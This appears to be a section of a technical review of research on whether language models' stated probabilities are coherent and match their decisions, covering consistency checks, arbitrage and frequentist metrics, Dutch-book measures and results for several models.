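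Sun and colleagues also divided each model's losses into two parts. Let *L*(*a*, *p*\*) be the expected cost of action *a* when the correct probability is *p*\*. Let *a*\* be the best action given *p*\*, *b* the best action given the probability the model stated, and *â* the action it took. Then

$$L(\hat a,p^*) - L(a^*,p^*) = \bigl[L(b,p^*) - L(a^*,p^*)\bigr] + \bigl[L(\hat a,p^*) - L(b,p^*)\bigr]$$

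The part in the first brackets is the loss from stating the wrong probability, and the rest is the loss from not acting on the stated probability. The second part can be negative. Suppose that a false alarm has a loss of 3, a missed case has a loss of 7 and the correct probability is 0.40. The expected loss is then 1.8 from acting and 2.8 from not acting. If a model states 0.20, which is below the threshold of 0.3, but acts anyway, its action reflects the evidence better than its stated probability does, and it avoids the whole loss from the mistaken probability.

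With five features, GPT-5.5 stated about equally good probabilities with and without reasoning, but the loss from failing to act on them was about four times as large without reasoning. To find out why, the researchers compared its decisions in three settings. In the first, it decided in a separate conversation; in the second, it decided right after stating its probability; and in the third, it was given its probability but not the data. The table shows how often the decision matched the probability.

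| | Separate conversations | Same conversation | Probability supplied, no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 98.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 87.0% | 89.9% | 87.7% |

With reasoning, nearly all the mismatches disappeared when the model was given the probability. Its few errors in separate conversations therefore probably came from using a slightly different probability, not from an inability to apply the costs. Without reasoning, supplying the probability hardly helped, which suggests the model often made the wrong decision from the right number. Sun and colleagues note that it might also have ignored the number.

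Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied decisions in which the uncertain event was the model's own success. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code, and the tasks were chosen so that the model would succeed at half of them. Before each contract, the model stated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined. Afterwards, it learned how it had done.

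All the models were overconfident, but they almost always accepted contracts whose stated likelihood was above some threshold and declined those below it. The researchers conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated likelihoods. The method limits the support for this conclusion, because each model stated a likelihood and then a decision in one short reply and could easily make them match. The researchers also fitted a threshold to each model's decisions at each level of accumulated profit, whereas Sun and colleagues specified the thresholds in advance.

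A bettor who cares only about expected profit should accept these contracts whenever the chance of success is above 50%. The models usually required more, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. For example, if a model with no profit yet is indifferent at a stated likelihood of 0.70, and gaining a dollar is worth 1 to it, then losing a dollar must be worth −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. But this assumes that 0.70 is the model's credence. A model with no risk aversion would make the same choices if its credence were 0.50 but it stated 0.70.

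By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the offers, which is the right proportion, and its profits rose. Its stated likelihoods fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues see this as a sign of high risk aversion, but the model may also have taken its failures into account when making decisions and not when stating likelihoods.

The size of a model's bet can indicate how likely it is to be right, even when nobody asks it for a probability. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly, and to stake between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction at even odds. Predictions were right 74% of the time when the stake was 1,000 or less, and 89% of the time when it was between 10,000 and 40,000. Of the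 170 bets of 40,000 or more, two were wrong.

The stakes therefore reflected real differences in how predictable the answers were, but they are hard to turn into credences. Qwen 3 Max staked a single coin on every question in one round and bet far more in the next, so a small stake did not always mean a low credence. Todasco did not ask for probabilities, so his results can't show whether the models' bets would have matched them.

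### Why do the studies disagree?

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose a model states probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 on five questions, but bets as though each were ten points lower. The stated probabilities and those implied by the bets rank the questions identically, so the concordance is perfect. If each market price is five points below the stated probability, the stated probabilities always favour Yes, but the model always bets on No. Pal and colleagues would find the model completely inconsistent, while on Smolin and Wilder's main test it would be completely predictable. Smolin and Wilder's comparison of thresholds would reveal the ten-point shift, and for GPT-5.6 Terra any such shift was small.

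The results also depend heavily on how confidence is measured. Token probabilities taken after an instruction to answer only T or F give the model no room to reason, while the betting prompts allowed it. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer, including the stated probability. Llama's opposite scores on the factual questions show that changing the measure can reverse the conclusion about a model. But differences in measurement don't fully explain the results, because Pal and colleagues also found inconsistent bets when they used stated probabilities.

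The effect of newer models is harder to isolate because no model appears in both studies. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models did clearly better than weaker ones on the same tasks, which is good evidence that capability helps. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 was far less consistent when reasoning before deciding was switched off, which suggests that much of the improvement may come from this reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models Pal and colleagues tested, was only about as consistent as the small open models when users challenged its answers.

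The tasks also differ. The Metaculus questions are about future events, and the prompt gives almost no information about them, so the market's number is the most useful fact the model is given. In kidney screening and Werewolf, the prompt contains all the details of the case but no one else's estimate. A model could well have stable credences about a patient and very unstable ones about company revenues in 2027. None of these studies tested a newer model on the Metaculus bets, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 would bet more consistently there.

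Greater capability also doesn't guarantee that a model's decisions will match its stated probabilities, because a developer can train one without the other. Sun and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on forecasts of severe hail. Training on only decisions or only probabilities made the trained skill much better but barely improved the other. In both cases, when the researchers asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, the two matched less often than before, by 12 and 16 percentage points. Training on both improved both and left the rate of agreement about the same. The effect depends on the task, however, since agreement rose by 18 points when the researchers trained the model on decisions about patients from clinical notes.

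## How do consistency checks on probabilities work?

A consistency check compares a model's probabilities only with one another, so it needs no assumptions about what the model values. It also doesn't depend on how events turn out, so a researcher can run it today on questions about 2030.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks to find mistakes in systems whose answers people cannot verify. In one example, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% probability of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It should then give Argentina at least a 50% probability of surviving the group stage, because a team must do so to win the tournament. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

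A check consists of a relation *R* between questions and a relation *S* between forecasts. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a model gives to question *x*, the check requires that

$$R(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; S(F(x_1),\dots,F(x_n))$$

In the football example, *R* is "the first event cannot happen without the second" and *S* is "the first probability is no higher than the second". The same form works for answers that are not probabilities. Fluri and colleagues also checked whether a chess engine gave the same score to a position and its mirror image, and whether a model ever predicted a slower 100-metre world record for a later date.

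For forecasts, *S* has to hold for correct probabilities as well as for actual outcomes. The rule that the probability of two events both happening is the product of their separate probabilities holds for outcomes but can fail for correct probabilities. It always holds for outcomes coded as 0 or 1, because 1 × 1 is 1 and every other product is 0. But when someone tosses a fair coin, "heads" and "not tails" each have a probability of 0.5, and they both happen with probability 0.5, not 0.25. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires *S* to hold for any forecasts that an accurate model of the world would produce.

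### Ten checks

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks, all of which follow from the laws of probability. A vertical bar means "given".

| Check | Questions | Condition on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P*, not *P* | $F(P)+F(\text{not }P)=1$ |
| Paraphrase | *P*, *Q* with the same meaning | $F(P)=F(Q)$ |
| Consequence | *P*, *Q*, where *P* implies *Q* | $F(P)\le F(Q)$ |
| AndOr | *P*, *Q*, both, either | $F(P)+F(Q)=F(P\text{ or }Q)+F(P\text{ and }Q)$ |
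| And | *P*, *Q*, both | $\max(F(P)+F(Q)-1,\,0)\le F(P\text{ and }Q)\le \min(F(P),F(Q))$ |
| Or | *P*, *Q*, either | $\max(F(P),F(Q))\le F(P\text{ or }Q)\le \min(1,\,F(P)+F(Q))$ |
| But | *P*, *Q* without *P*, either | $F(P\text{ or }Q)=F(P)+F(Q\text{ and not }P)$ |
| Cond | *P*, *Q* given *P*, both | $F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)=F(P\text{ and }Q)$ |
| CondCond | *P*, *Q* given *P*, *R* given both, all three | $F(P)\,F(Q\mid P)\,F(R\mid P\text{ and }Q)=F(P\text{ and }Q\text{ and }R)$ |
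| ExpEvidence | *P*, *Q*, *P* given *Q*, *P* given not *Q* | $F(P)=F(P\mid Q)F(Q)+F(P\mid \text{not }Q)(1-F(Q))$ |

One test question, taken from Metaculus, asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. Suppose a model gives this a probability of 0.10. The negation check requires the model to give a probability of 0.90 that SpaceX will not do so, and the paraphrase check requires 0.10 again when the question is reworded. Landing people also means landing a spacecraft, so the consequence check requires at least 0.10 for "Will SpaceX land any spacecraft on Mars before 2030?"

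The conditional check, Cond, needs a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event if another occurs. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.10 to SpaceX landing people on Mars before 2030, and a probability of 0.60 to a NASA astronaut being among them if it does. To be consistent, it must assign 0.10 × 0.60, or 0.06, to SpaceX landing people there by then with a NASA astronaut among them.

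The expected-evidence check, ExpEvidence, uses the same calculation as the earlier fever example. Let *Q* be the event that SpaceX lands an uncrewed ship on Mars before 2029, and suppose the model assigns it a probability of 0.25. If the model assigns a crewed landing 0.34 given *Q* and 0.02 given not *Q*, its overall probability for a crewed landing should be 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.10. The overall probability must always lie between the two conditional ones, so a model that assigned 0.10 overall, but 0.20 given *Q* and 0.15 given not *Q*, would be inconsistent whatever probability it assigned to *Q*.

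No single check is hard to pass. A forecaster who gives 0.2 to *P*, 0.3 to *Q*, 0.4 to "*P* and *Q*" and 0.1 to "*P* or *Q*" satisfies the AndOr equation, because 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.4 + 0.1, but rates both events happening as more likely than at least one happening. The And check catches this. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Such a forecaster also passes the consequence, And, Or and AndOr checks, and fails only But, Cond and CondCond.

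### The arbitrage metric

A model will rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so researchers need to measure how large the violation is. For negation, Fluri and colleagues used the distance between *F*(*P*) and 1 − *F*(not *P*), and for predictions over time they used a rank correlation. It is hard to compare the severity of violations across these two measures. Paleka and colleagues also object that the distance is the same for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 as for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, since both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1.

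Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric measures each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee, since incoherent prices permit a Dutch book. With fixed prices this profit would be unlimited, because the trader could keep repeating the same bets. They therefore treat the forecasts as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a design from the economist Robin Hanson in which the price rises as the trader buys.

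A share pays 1 if the event happens. Each share that the trader buys raises the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by 1, so a small rise in price *dp* requires the trader to buy *dp*/(*p*(1 − *p*)) shares at a price of *p* each. Moving the price from $p_0$ to *p′* therefore costs

$$\int_{p_0}^{p'} p\cdot\frac{dp}{p(1-p)} = \int_{p_0}^{p'}\frac{dp}{1-p} = \ln(1-p_0)-\ln(1-p')$$

The trader loses this amount if the event does not happen. If it does happen, the shares pay out, and the profit after subtracting their cost is $\ln p' - \ln p_0$. For instance, a trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60 earns 0.18 if the event happens and loses 0.22 if it does not. The same formulas apply when a trader lowers the price by selling.

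With several related questions, the trader can move every price. The metric is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee:

$$V = \max_{p_1,\dots,p_n}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(\omega)$$

Here ω ranges over the logically possible combinations of answers, and $g_i(\omega)$ is the profit on question *i* if the answers turn out to be ω. If the condition of a conditional question fails, the profit on that question is zero, as in de Finetti's called-off bets. If the forecasts are coherent, *V* is zero, just as coherent betting quotients rule out a Dutch book.

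For negation, let *a* be the forecast for *P* and *b* the forecast for not *P*. The trader moves them to *p* and 1 − *p*. The total profit is

$$2\ln p-\ln a-\ln(1-b)\ \text{ if }P\text{ happens, and}\quad 2\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-a)-\ln b\ \text{ if not}$$

A higher *p* increases the profit if *P* happens and reduces it if *P* doesn't, so the trader guarantees the most by making the two equal. This gives

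$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-b)}{(1-a)\,b}}, \qquad V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the square root in the left-hand formula is √(0.2/0.3), or 0.816, so *p* is about 0.45. The corrected forecasts are 0.45 and 0.55, and the guaranteed profit is −2 ln(0.447 + 0.548), or about 0.01. For forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, the corrected forecasts are about 0.97 and 0.03, and the profit is about 0.057, more than five times as large.

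The difference comes from the logarithms, which depend on ratios between probabilities. A forecast of 0.6 for not *P* implies 0.4 for *P*, so in the milder case the model has in effect given *P* both 0.5 and 0.4. In the other case it has given *P* both 0.89 and 0.99, so its probability that *P* will fail is 11% on one answer and 1% on the other. When two estimates of the same probability differ by a small amount *d* and lie near *p*, the profit is roughly

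$$V\approx\frac{d^2}{4p(1-p)}$$

The same small gap therefore counts about 25 times as much near 0.99 as near 0.5. A gap one tenth the size counts about a hundredth as much, so trivial differences don't dominate the score. Whether a gap near 0 or 1 does more harm depends on the decision. An insurer would care a lot whether the probability of a flood was 1% or 11%, but a patient who should be tested at any probability above one sixth should be tested at both 0.89 and 0.99.

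The paraphrase formula is the same, with the forecast for the reworded question in place of 1 − *b*. With more than two paraphrases, the log odds of the corrected forecast are the average of the paraphrases' log odds. The conditional check also reduces to this formula, because the trader in effect compares two estimates of the probability of "*P* and *Q*", the direct forecast and the product of the forecasts for *P* and for *Q* given *P*. Paleka and colleagues compute most of the other checks numerically. They move all the prices so that the trader's profit grows equally in every possible outcome, and stop when no more guaranteed profit is available.

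They count a set of forecasts as a failure when *V* is at least 0.01, roughly the value for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. This cut-off is a choice, and it is quite lenient for unlikely events. In the Mars example, the joint forecast should be 0.06. A joint forecast of 0.09 is 50% too high, but *V* is only 0.003, so the model passes. A joint forecast of 0.12 would fail, with *V* at 0.011, but it is already higher than the 0.10 forecast for the landing itself.

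### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues' other measure compares a violation with the error a good forecaster might make by chance. They imagine a forecaster with an accurate simulation of the world, who runs it *n* times for each question and reports how often the event happened. The estimate for an event with true probability *p* would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Even this forecaster's estimates for *P* and not *P* would rarely sum to exactly 1, because they come from different runs.

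The frequentist metric divides the size of a violation by its standard deviation for such a forecaster, leaving out the factor that depends on *n*. For negation it is

$$v=\frac{|F(P)+F(\text{not }P)-1|}{\sqrt{F(P)(1-F(P))+F(\text{not }P)(1-F(\text{not }P))+0.001}}$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are 0 or 1. To decide what counts as a failure, Paleka and colleagues set *n* to 400 and allow 2.58 standard deviations, which such a forecaster would exceed only 1% of the time. This gives a threshold of 2.58/√400, or 0.129. They chose these values to give the two metrics similar thresholds on simple examples.

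| Forecasts for *P* and not *P* | Sum | Corrected forecasts | Arbitrage (fails from 0.01) | Frequentist (fails above 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

The frequentist metric also grows near 0 and 1, because a simulation gives more precise estimates of very likely and very unlikely events, but it grows less steeply than the arbitrage metric. For small violations of negation, the arbitrage metric is about half the square of the frequentist one, so a few extreme errors raise an average arbitrage score much more than an average frequentist score.

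This metric allows for the imaginary forecaster's noise, not that of the model under test. With 400 simulations, the forecaster's estimates near 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.025. Yamin and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.10 when they asked language models the same medical questions repeatedly. A model with perfectly coherent credences and that much noise in its stated probabilities would fail the negation check about half the time at probabilities near 0.5. Paleka and colleagues leave estimating a particular model's variance to future work.

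### Small checks and whole sets of forecasts

A model can pass every small check and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives each of three candidates a 0.5 probability of winning an election, and zero probability to any two of them both winning. Each pair of candidates passes the And check, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 is zero. But only one candidate can win, so the three probabilities should add up to at most 1, and they add up to 1.5.

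Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for a Dutch book across a whole set of forecasts at once. Unlike Paleka and colleagues, they keep prices fixed and limit the trader's total stakes to 1. Their measure is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\,(\omega_i-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for event *i*, $b_i$ the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and $\omega_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A computer can solve this exactly as a linear program. The answer is also the smallest number *e* such that moving each forecast by at most *e* would make the whole set coherent. In the election example it is one twelfth, or 0.083. Lowering each candidate to 5/12 and raising each pair to 1/12 removes the conflict, although it doesn't produce sensible forecasts. To add the fact that two candidates cannot both win, a researcher would exclude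 those outcomes from ω, and the measure would rise to one sixth.

Andrews and Sarkar apply this to forecasts of share prices. They divide a stock's possible next-day return into four ranges, then ask for the probabilities of 14 events, which are all the combinations of ranges except "none" and "all". In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. At these prices, a trader who buys a third of a unit bet on each separate range and sells a third of a unit bet on the combination gains 0.011 whatever the stock does.

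This measure detects every inconsistency within the chosen set, but it has drawbacks. It gives 0.05 both for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 and for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, so it does not penalise errors near certainty more heavily. Adding events can raise the score but never lower it, which makes scores for sets of different sizes hard to compare. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of questions, as thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes the standard result that testing full coherence is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checks on a few questions at a time remain fast, so large collections of ordinary forecasting questions generally need them.

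### From base questions to scores

Andrews and Sarkar build their events from numbers, so the logical relations between them are known. Questions about politics or technology need more preparation. Paleka and colleagues start with base questions, each of which has a title, a resolution date and a body that states exactly what counts as a yes. They took 242 that passed a quality check from Metaculus and a similar website, Manifold, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write others from news articles. News articles mostly describe things that happened, so the answers to these questions would usually be yes. To correct for this, they also had GPT-4o write variations, for example by changing a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. Another 900 questions concern events up to 2028.

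GPT-4o then combined the base questions into groups for the checks. A negation or a paraphrase needs only one base question, but a conditional check needs two, and most pairs make odd combinations, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. To avoid combinations like this, Paleka and colleagues had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance from 0 to 10 and kept the top 200 for each check.

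In another call, a model verified the logic of each group. For the consequence check, the instructions told the model to reject any pair that needs an extra assumption. For example, going from "at least half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050" to "Asia has at least 3 billion people in 2050" requires an assumption about the size of the world's population. The model was also told to reject a "consequence" that only makes the original question vaguer.

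The forecaster under test then receives each surviving question in a separate query, with its title, body and dates but not the other questions in its group. The two metrics score the resulting probabilities for each group, and averaging those scores across groups gives the forecaster's score on each check. A 2025 paper, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, reuses the 2028 questions and both metrics to compare a small model before and after it was trained to forecast.

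### Violations that come from the test

A model can fail a check without making a mistake if the questions are not related in the way the researcher intended. This could easily happen with the Mars question, whose title covers landings "before 2030" but whose body includes any landing up to 31 December 2030. A careful forecaster should give a higher probability to a paraphrase based on the body than to one based on the title.

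Fluri and colleagues removed invalid paraphrases by hand and say they may have missed some. Paleka and colleagues used feedback from human reviewers to improve their instructions, but rely mainly on a model to verify each group of questions. One weakness is that GPT-4o wrote the questions, checked them and was also one of the models tested. If it fails to detect a difference in wording when it verifies a pair, it may fail to detect it again when it forecasts, and so pass the check. A model that interprets the criteria more accurately would detect the difference and fail.

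A statement and its supposed negation can both be false. "A Republican will win the presidential election" and "a Democrat will win" cannot both be true, but both could be false, so forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4 are coherent even though the negation check would reject them. The problem is less obvious in the Mars question, whose criteria require the crew to survive the landing and at least one person to go outside. If its supposed negation were "Will SpaceX fail to land anyone on Mars alive?", both answers would be no if the crew landed safely but never left the ship. Negating the full resolution criteria avoids this problem, as Fluri and colleagues did when they paired "over half of the US Senate" with "less than or equal to half".

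Conditional questions are harder to control because a model may answer a question about causes instead. Suppose it gives 0.20 to SpaceX doubling in value by 2028, and 0.06 to the company both doubling in value and landing people on Mars. Its probability of a landing given the doubling should then be 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.30. The doubling matters here mostly as a sign that the Mars programme is going well. But a model might take the question to be whether the doubling would *cause* a landing, and answer 0.10, the same as if the value had not doubled. It would then fail the conditional check, because 0.20 × 0.10 is 0.02, not 0.06. It could still pass the expected-evidence check by answering 0.10 whether or not the value doubled.

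Fluri and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing related events with no obvious causal connection. Paleka and colleagues' relevance filter may increase it, because it favours pairs that invite a causal reading. Its instructions give the example of a Trump election victory and economic growth, which it treats as relevant because one might affect the other. Wording such as "among the possible futures in which SpaceX doubles in value, in what share does it land people on Mars?" would be a more direct safeguard.

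The wording of a question can also seem to carry information about the person asking. Dragonevskiy gives a simple example of how training could cause this. Two authors write equal amounts of text, and one asserts a claim while the other denies it. The author who asserts the claim writes 60% of the formal text, and the author who denies it writes 60% of the casual text. A language model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 in a formal context and 0.4 in a casual one. A trader who buys a bet on the claim at 0.4 and sells the same bet at 0.6 makes 0.2 whether or not the claim is true.

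In the model's training text, style is evidence of who is writing, so the model has not reasoned badly about that text. Dragonevskiy replies that users choose the language and format of a question freely, so these are not evidence about the claim and the model should ignore them. This is convincing for formatting, but less so for the content of a question. People are more likely to ask whether a bank will collapse when the bank is in trouble, and a question that begins "Given that SpaceX lands an uncrewed ship in 2028" may suggest that the asker knows of a planned mission.

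Keeping the surrounding text the same for every question in a group helps, because even a model that treats the text as evidence should then give coherent answers. Andrews and Sarkar used this design to test the effect of short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and most of the notes increased incoherence. But the design does not work for every note. One note gave the asker's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, and it appeared with questions about an event and with questions about its complement. A model that gave the asker's opinion some weight in each conversation would raise both forecasts, so its answers would conflict because the evidence it received was conflicting.

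Forecasts can influence the events they describe. If a trusted model gives a 90% probability that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the model instead gives a 90% probability that the bank will survive, depositors may leave their money in and the bank may survive. Either forecast could be accurate once published, yet the two probabilities sum to 1.8 instead of 1. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not account for such cases.

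Random variation between answers is easier to measure. Fluri and colleagues took the median of several runs, and also asked the models exactly the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large violations they had found with paraphrases. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers from an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and incoherence fell only modestly, since 95% of its answers were identical every time. Averaging tells a researcher more about the model's typical forecast, but a user who asks once still gets an answer with random variation. Rounding matters little in Andrews and Sarkar's study because they asked for four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can create a guaranteed profit of at most 0.00005. If a model rounds to whole percentages, the limit is 0.005.

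A model that sees related questions together can adjust its answers to make them consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events in one query, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. Paleka and colleagues prevent this by asking each question in a separate query. Andrews and Sarkar normally do the same, to imitate users who ask different questions in unconnected sessions. The drawback is that two instances of a model, in Smolin and Wilder's sense, can each have coherent credences and still disagree with each other. A user who combines their answers will have incoherent probabilities whether or not each instance is coherent.

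## How consistent are language models' probabilities?

Recent language models are fairly coherent when they answer related questions in one conversation, but much less coherent when they answer each question in a separate conversation. The newest test of this, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, the open model Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that does not reason before it answers. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, and included whether the next animated Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

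The researchers built ten scenarios for each of three laws. Two of the laws underlie the paraphrase and consequence checks, and the third requires the probabilities of all possible outcomes to sum to 1. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and law allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When a model answered all of a scenario's questions in one conversation, Gemini was incoherent in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of 30.

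These rates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per law. They also leave out the size of the gaps, and even a gap of 0.01 between two wordings permits a Dutch book, as a gap of 0.30 does. But the difference between the two settings is large, and it agrees with Andrews and Sarkar's finding that an open model's incoherence almost disappeared when all the questions were in one query.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the rules of probability but have no common representation that persists across conversations. That seems right, though coherence within a conversation is weak evidence of coherent credences, because a model can make each answer consistent with its earlier ones.

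### Early forecasting experiments

The first large tests used much weaker models. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and counted a violation as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives that limit in terms of probabilities or ranks.

| Check | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | What counts as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% | The two forecasts miss a sum of 1 by more than 0.20 |
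| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% | Two wordings differ by more than 0.20 |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% | Forecasts and years have a rank correlation below 0.6 |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% | Two products differ by more than 0.04 |

For the monotonicity questions, the model had to predict a quantity for five different years between 2025 and 2040. One example was the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest, which can't go down over time. For the Bayes' rule questions, the model had to estimate *P*(*A*), *P*(*B*) and both conditional probabilities. *P*(*A* given *B*) × *P*(*B*) must equal *P*(*B* given *A*) × *P*(*A*), because both products are the probability that *A* and *B* both happen.

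The percentages in the table don't show that GPT-4 was five times worse at Bayes' rule than at negation, although Bayes' rule looks by far its hardest check. Fluri and colleagues scored the Bayes' rule check by the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 reaches the limit of 0.2. GPT-4's average score on this check was 0.25, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.06, while its average gap on negation was 0.10. A gap of 0.06 can still be a serious error, because products of probabilities are small numbers. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks like this one may continue to expose errors as models improve.

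In 2024, Paleka and colleagues ran their ten checks on several newer models, usually with 500 sets of questions per check. One of these models, o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, failed between 18% and 66% of the sets, depending on the check. These rates don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4, because the two models were tested differently. Paleka and colleagues counted forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation as a failure, though the sum is only 0.1 above 1. Fluri and colleagues required twice that gap for a strong violation. Paleka and colleagues' questions also came with detailed resolution criteria.

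### Answers pulled towards one half

Some of the errors follow a pattern. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths studied them with a method borrowed from psychology. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. For each pair of events *A* and *B*, they asked separately for the probabilities of *A*, *B*, both, either, *A* without *B*, and *B* without *A*. They then added and subtracted the answers in eight combinations that must each equal zero if the answers are coherent.

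If the answers were correct apart from random errors, each combination would average zero over many pairs. Combinations that added and subtracted the same number of terms did average near zero, but those with one extra added term averaged above zero, and those with two extra averaged higher still. People make the same errors, and their average deviation from zero is about twice as large with two extra terms as with one.

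An explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu and others had proposed for people, accounts for this. It assumes that somebody has a coherent underlying probability θ for each event but estimates it from a small mental sample of *N* cases. The person then combines the sample with a prior, a starting assumption of strength β that favours neither yes nor no. On average, the answer is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

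If *N* is 8 and β is 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so a probability of 0.10 becomes 0.18 and a probability of 0.50 does not change. If the underlying probabilities are 0.30 for rain, 0.30 for cold, 0.10 for both and 0.50 for either, the stated ones will be 0.34, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.50. "Rain without cold" and "cold without rain" will each go from 0.20 to 0.26.

| Combination that should equal zero | Extra added terms | Result |
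|---|---|---|
| *A* + *B* − both − either | 0 | 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.50 = 0 |
| *A* + (*B* without *A*) − either | 1 | 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Both + (*A* without *B*) + (*B* without *A*) − either | 2 | 0.18 + 0.26 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.20 |

Each added term contributes an extra 0.1, and each subtracted term removes an extra 0.1. Anyone who knew *N* and β could undo the distortion and recover coherent probabilities from the incoherent answers.

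Zhu and Griffiths suggest that language models behave this way because learning to predict the next token resembles Bayesian inference about whatever produced the text. The evidence for this is thin. They acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people misread some of their mental samples at random, fits the results equally well. They also acknowledge that their argument needs an assumption about the order of words that may not hold for tokens. Anything else that pulled answers towards 0.5, such as caution learned in training, would produce the same pattern. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would show the pattern in its most extreme form, with deviations of 0.5 and 1.

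The pull towards one half can't explain failures on negation. If a model turns *p* into 0.8*p* + 0.1, it turns 1 − *p* into 0.9 − 0.8*p*, and the two still sum to 1. Yet in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) found that models often fail negation checks on claims that nobody can currently settle. They had GPT-4o write claims with probabilities from 10% to 90%, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. They kept 517 and gave each a negation, a more specific version and a more general version, which they checked by hand.

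| Share of claims that failed | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation miss a sum of 1 by more than 0.10 | 59% | 53% | 72% |
| More specific claim not rated less likely | 34% | 37% | 42% |
| More general claim not rated more likely | 26% | 23% | 28% |

The models may have failed the negation checks because they judged how plausible each sentence sounded on its own, in which case a claim and its denial could both sound likely. Noise is not the main cause, because each probability was the average of five answers. If single answers varied with a standard deviation of 0.10, as Yamin and colleagues found on medical questions, a coherent model's probabilities for a claim and its denial would add up to less than 0.90 or more than 1.10 only about 11% of the time.

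Guessing is more likely to put two claims in the right order than to make two probabilities sum to 1. A model that picked numbers at random would fail the ordering tests 50% of the time and the negation test 81% of the time. GPT-4o failed them 34% and 59% of the time, which is about 30% less often than random guessing in each case.

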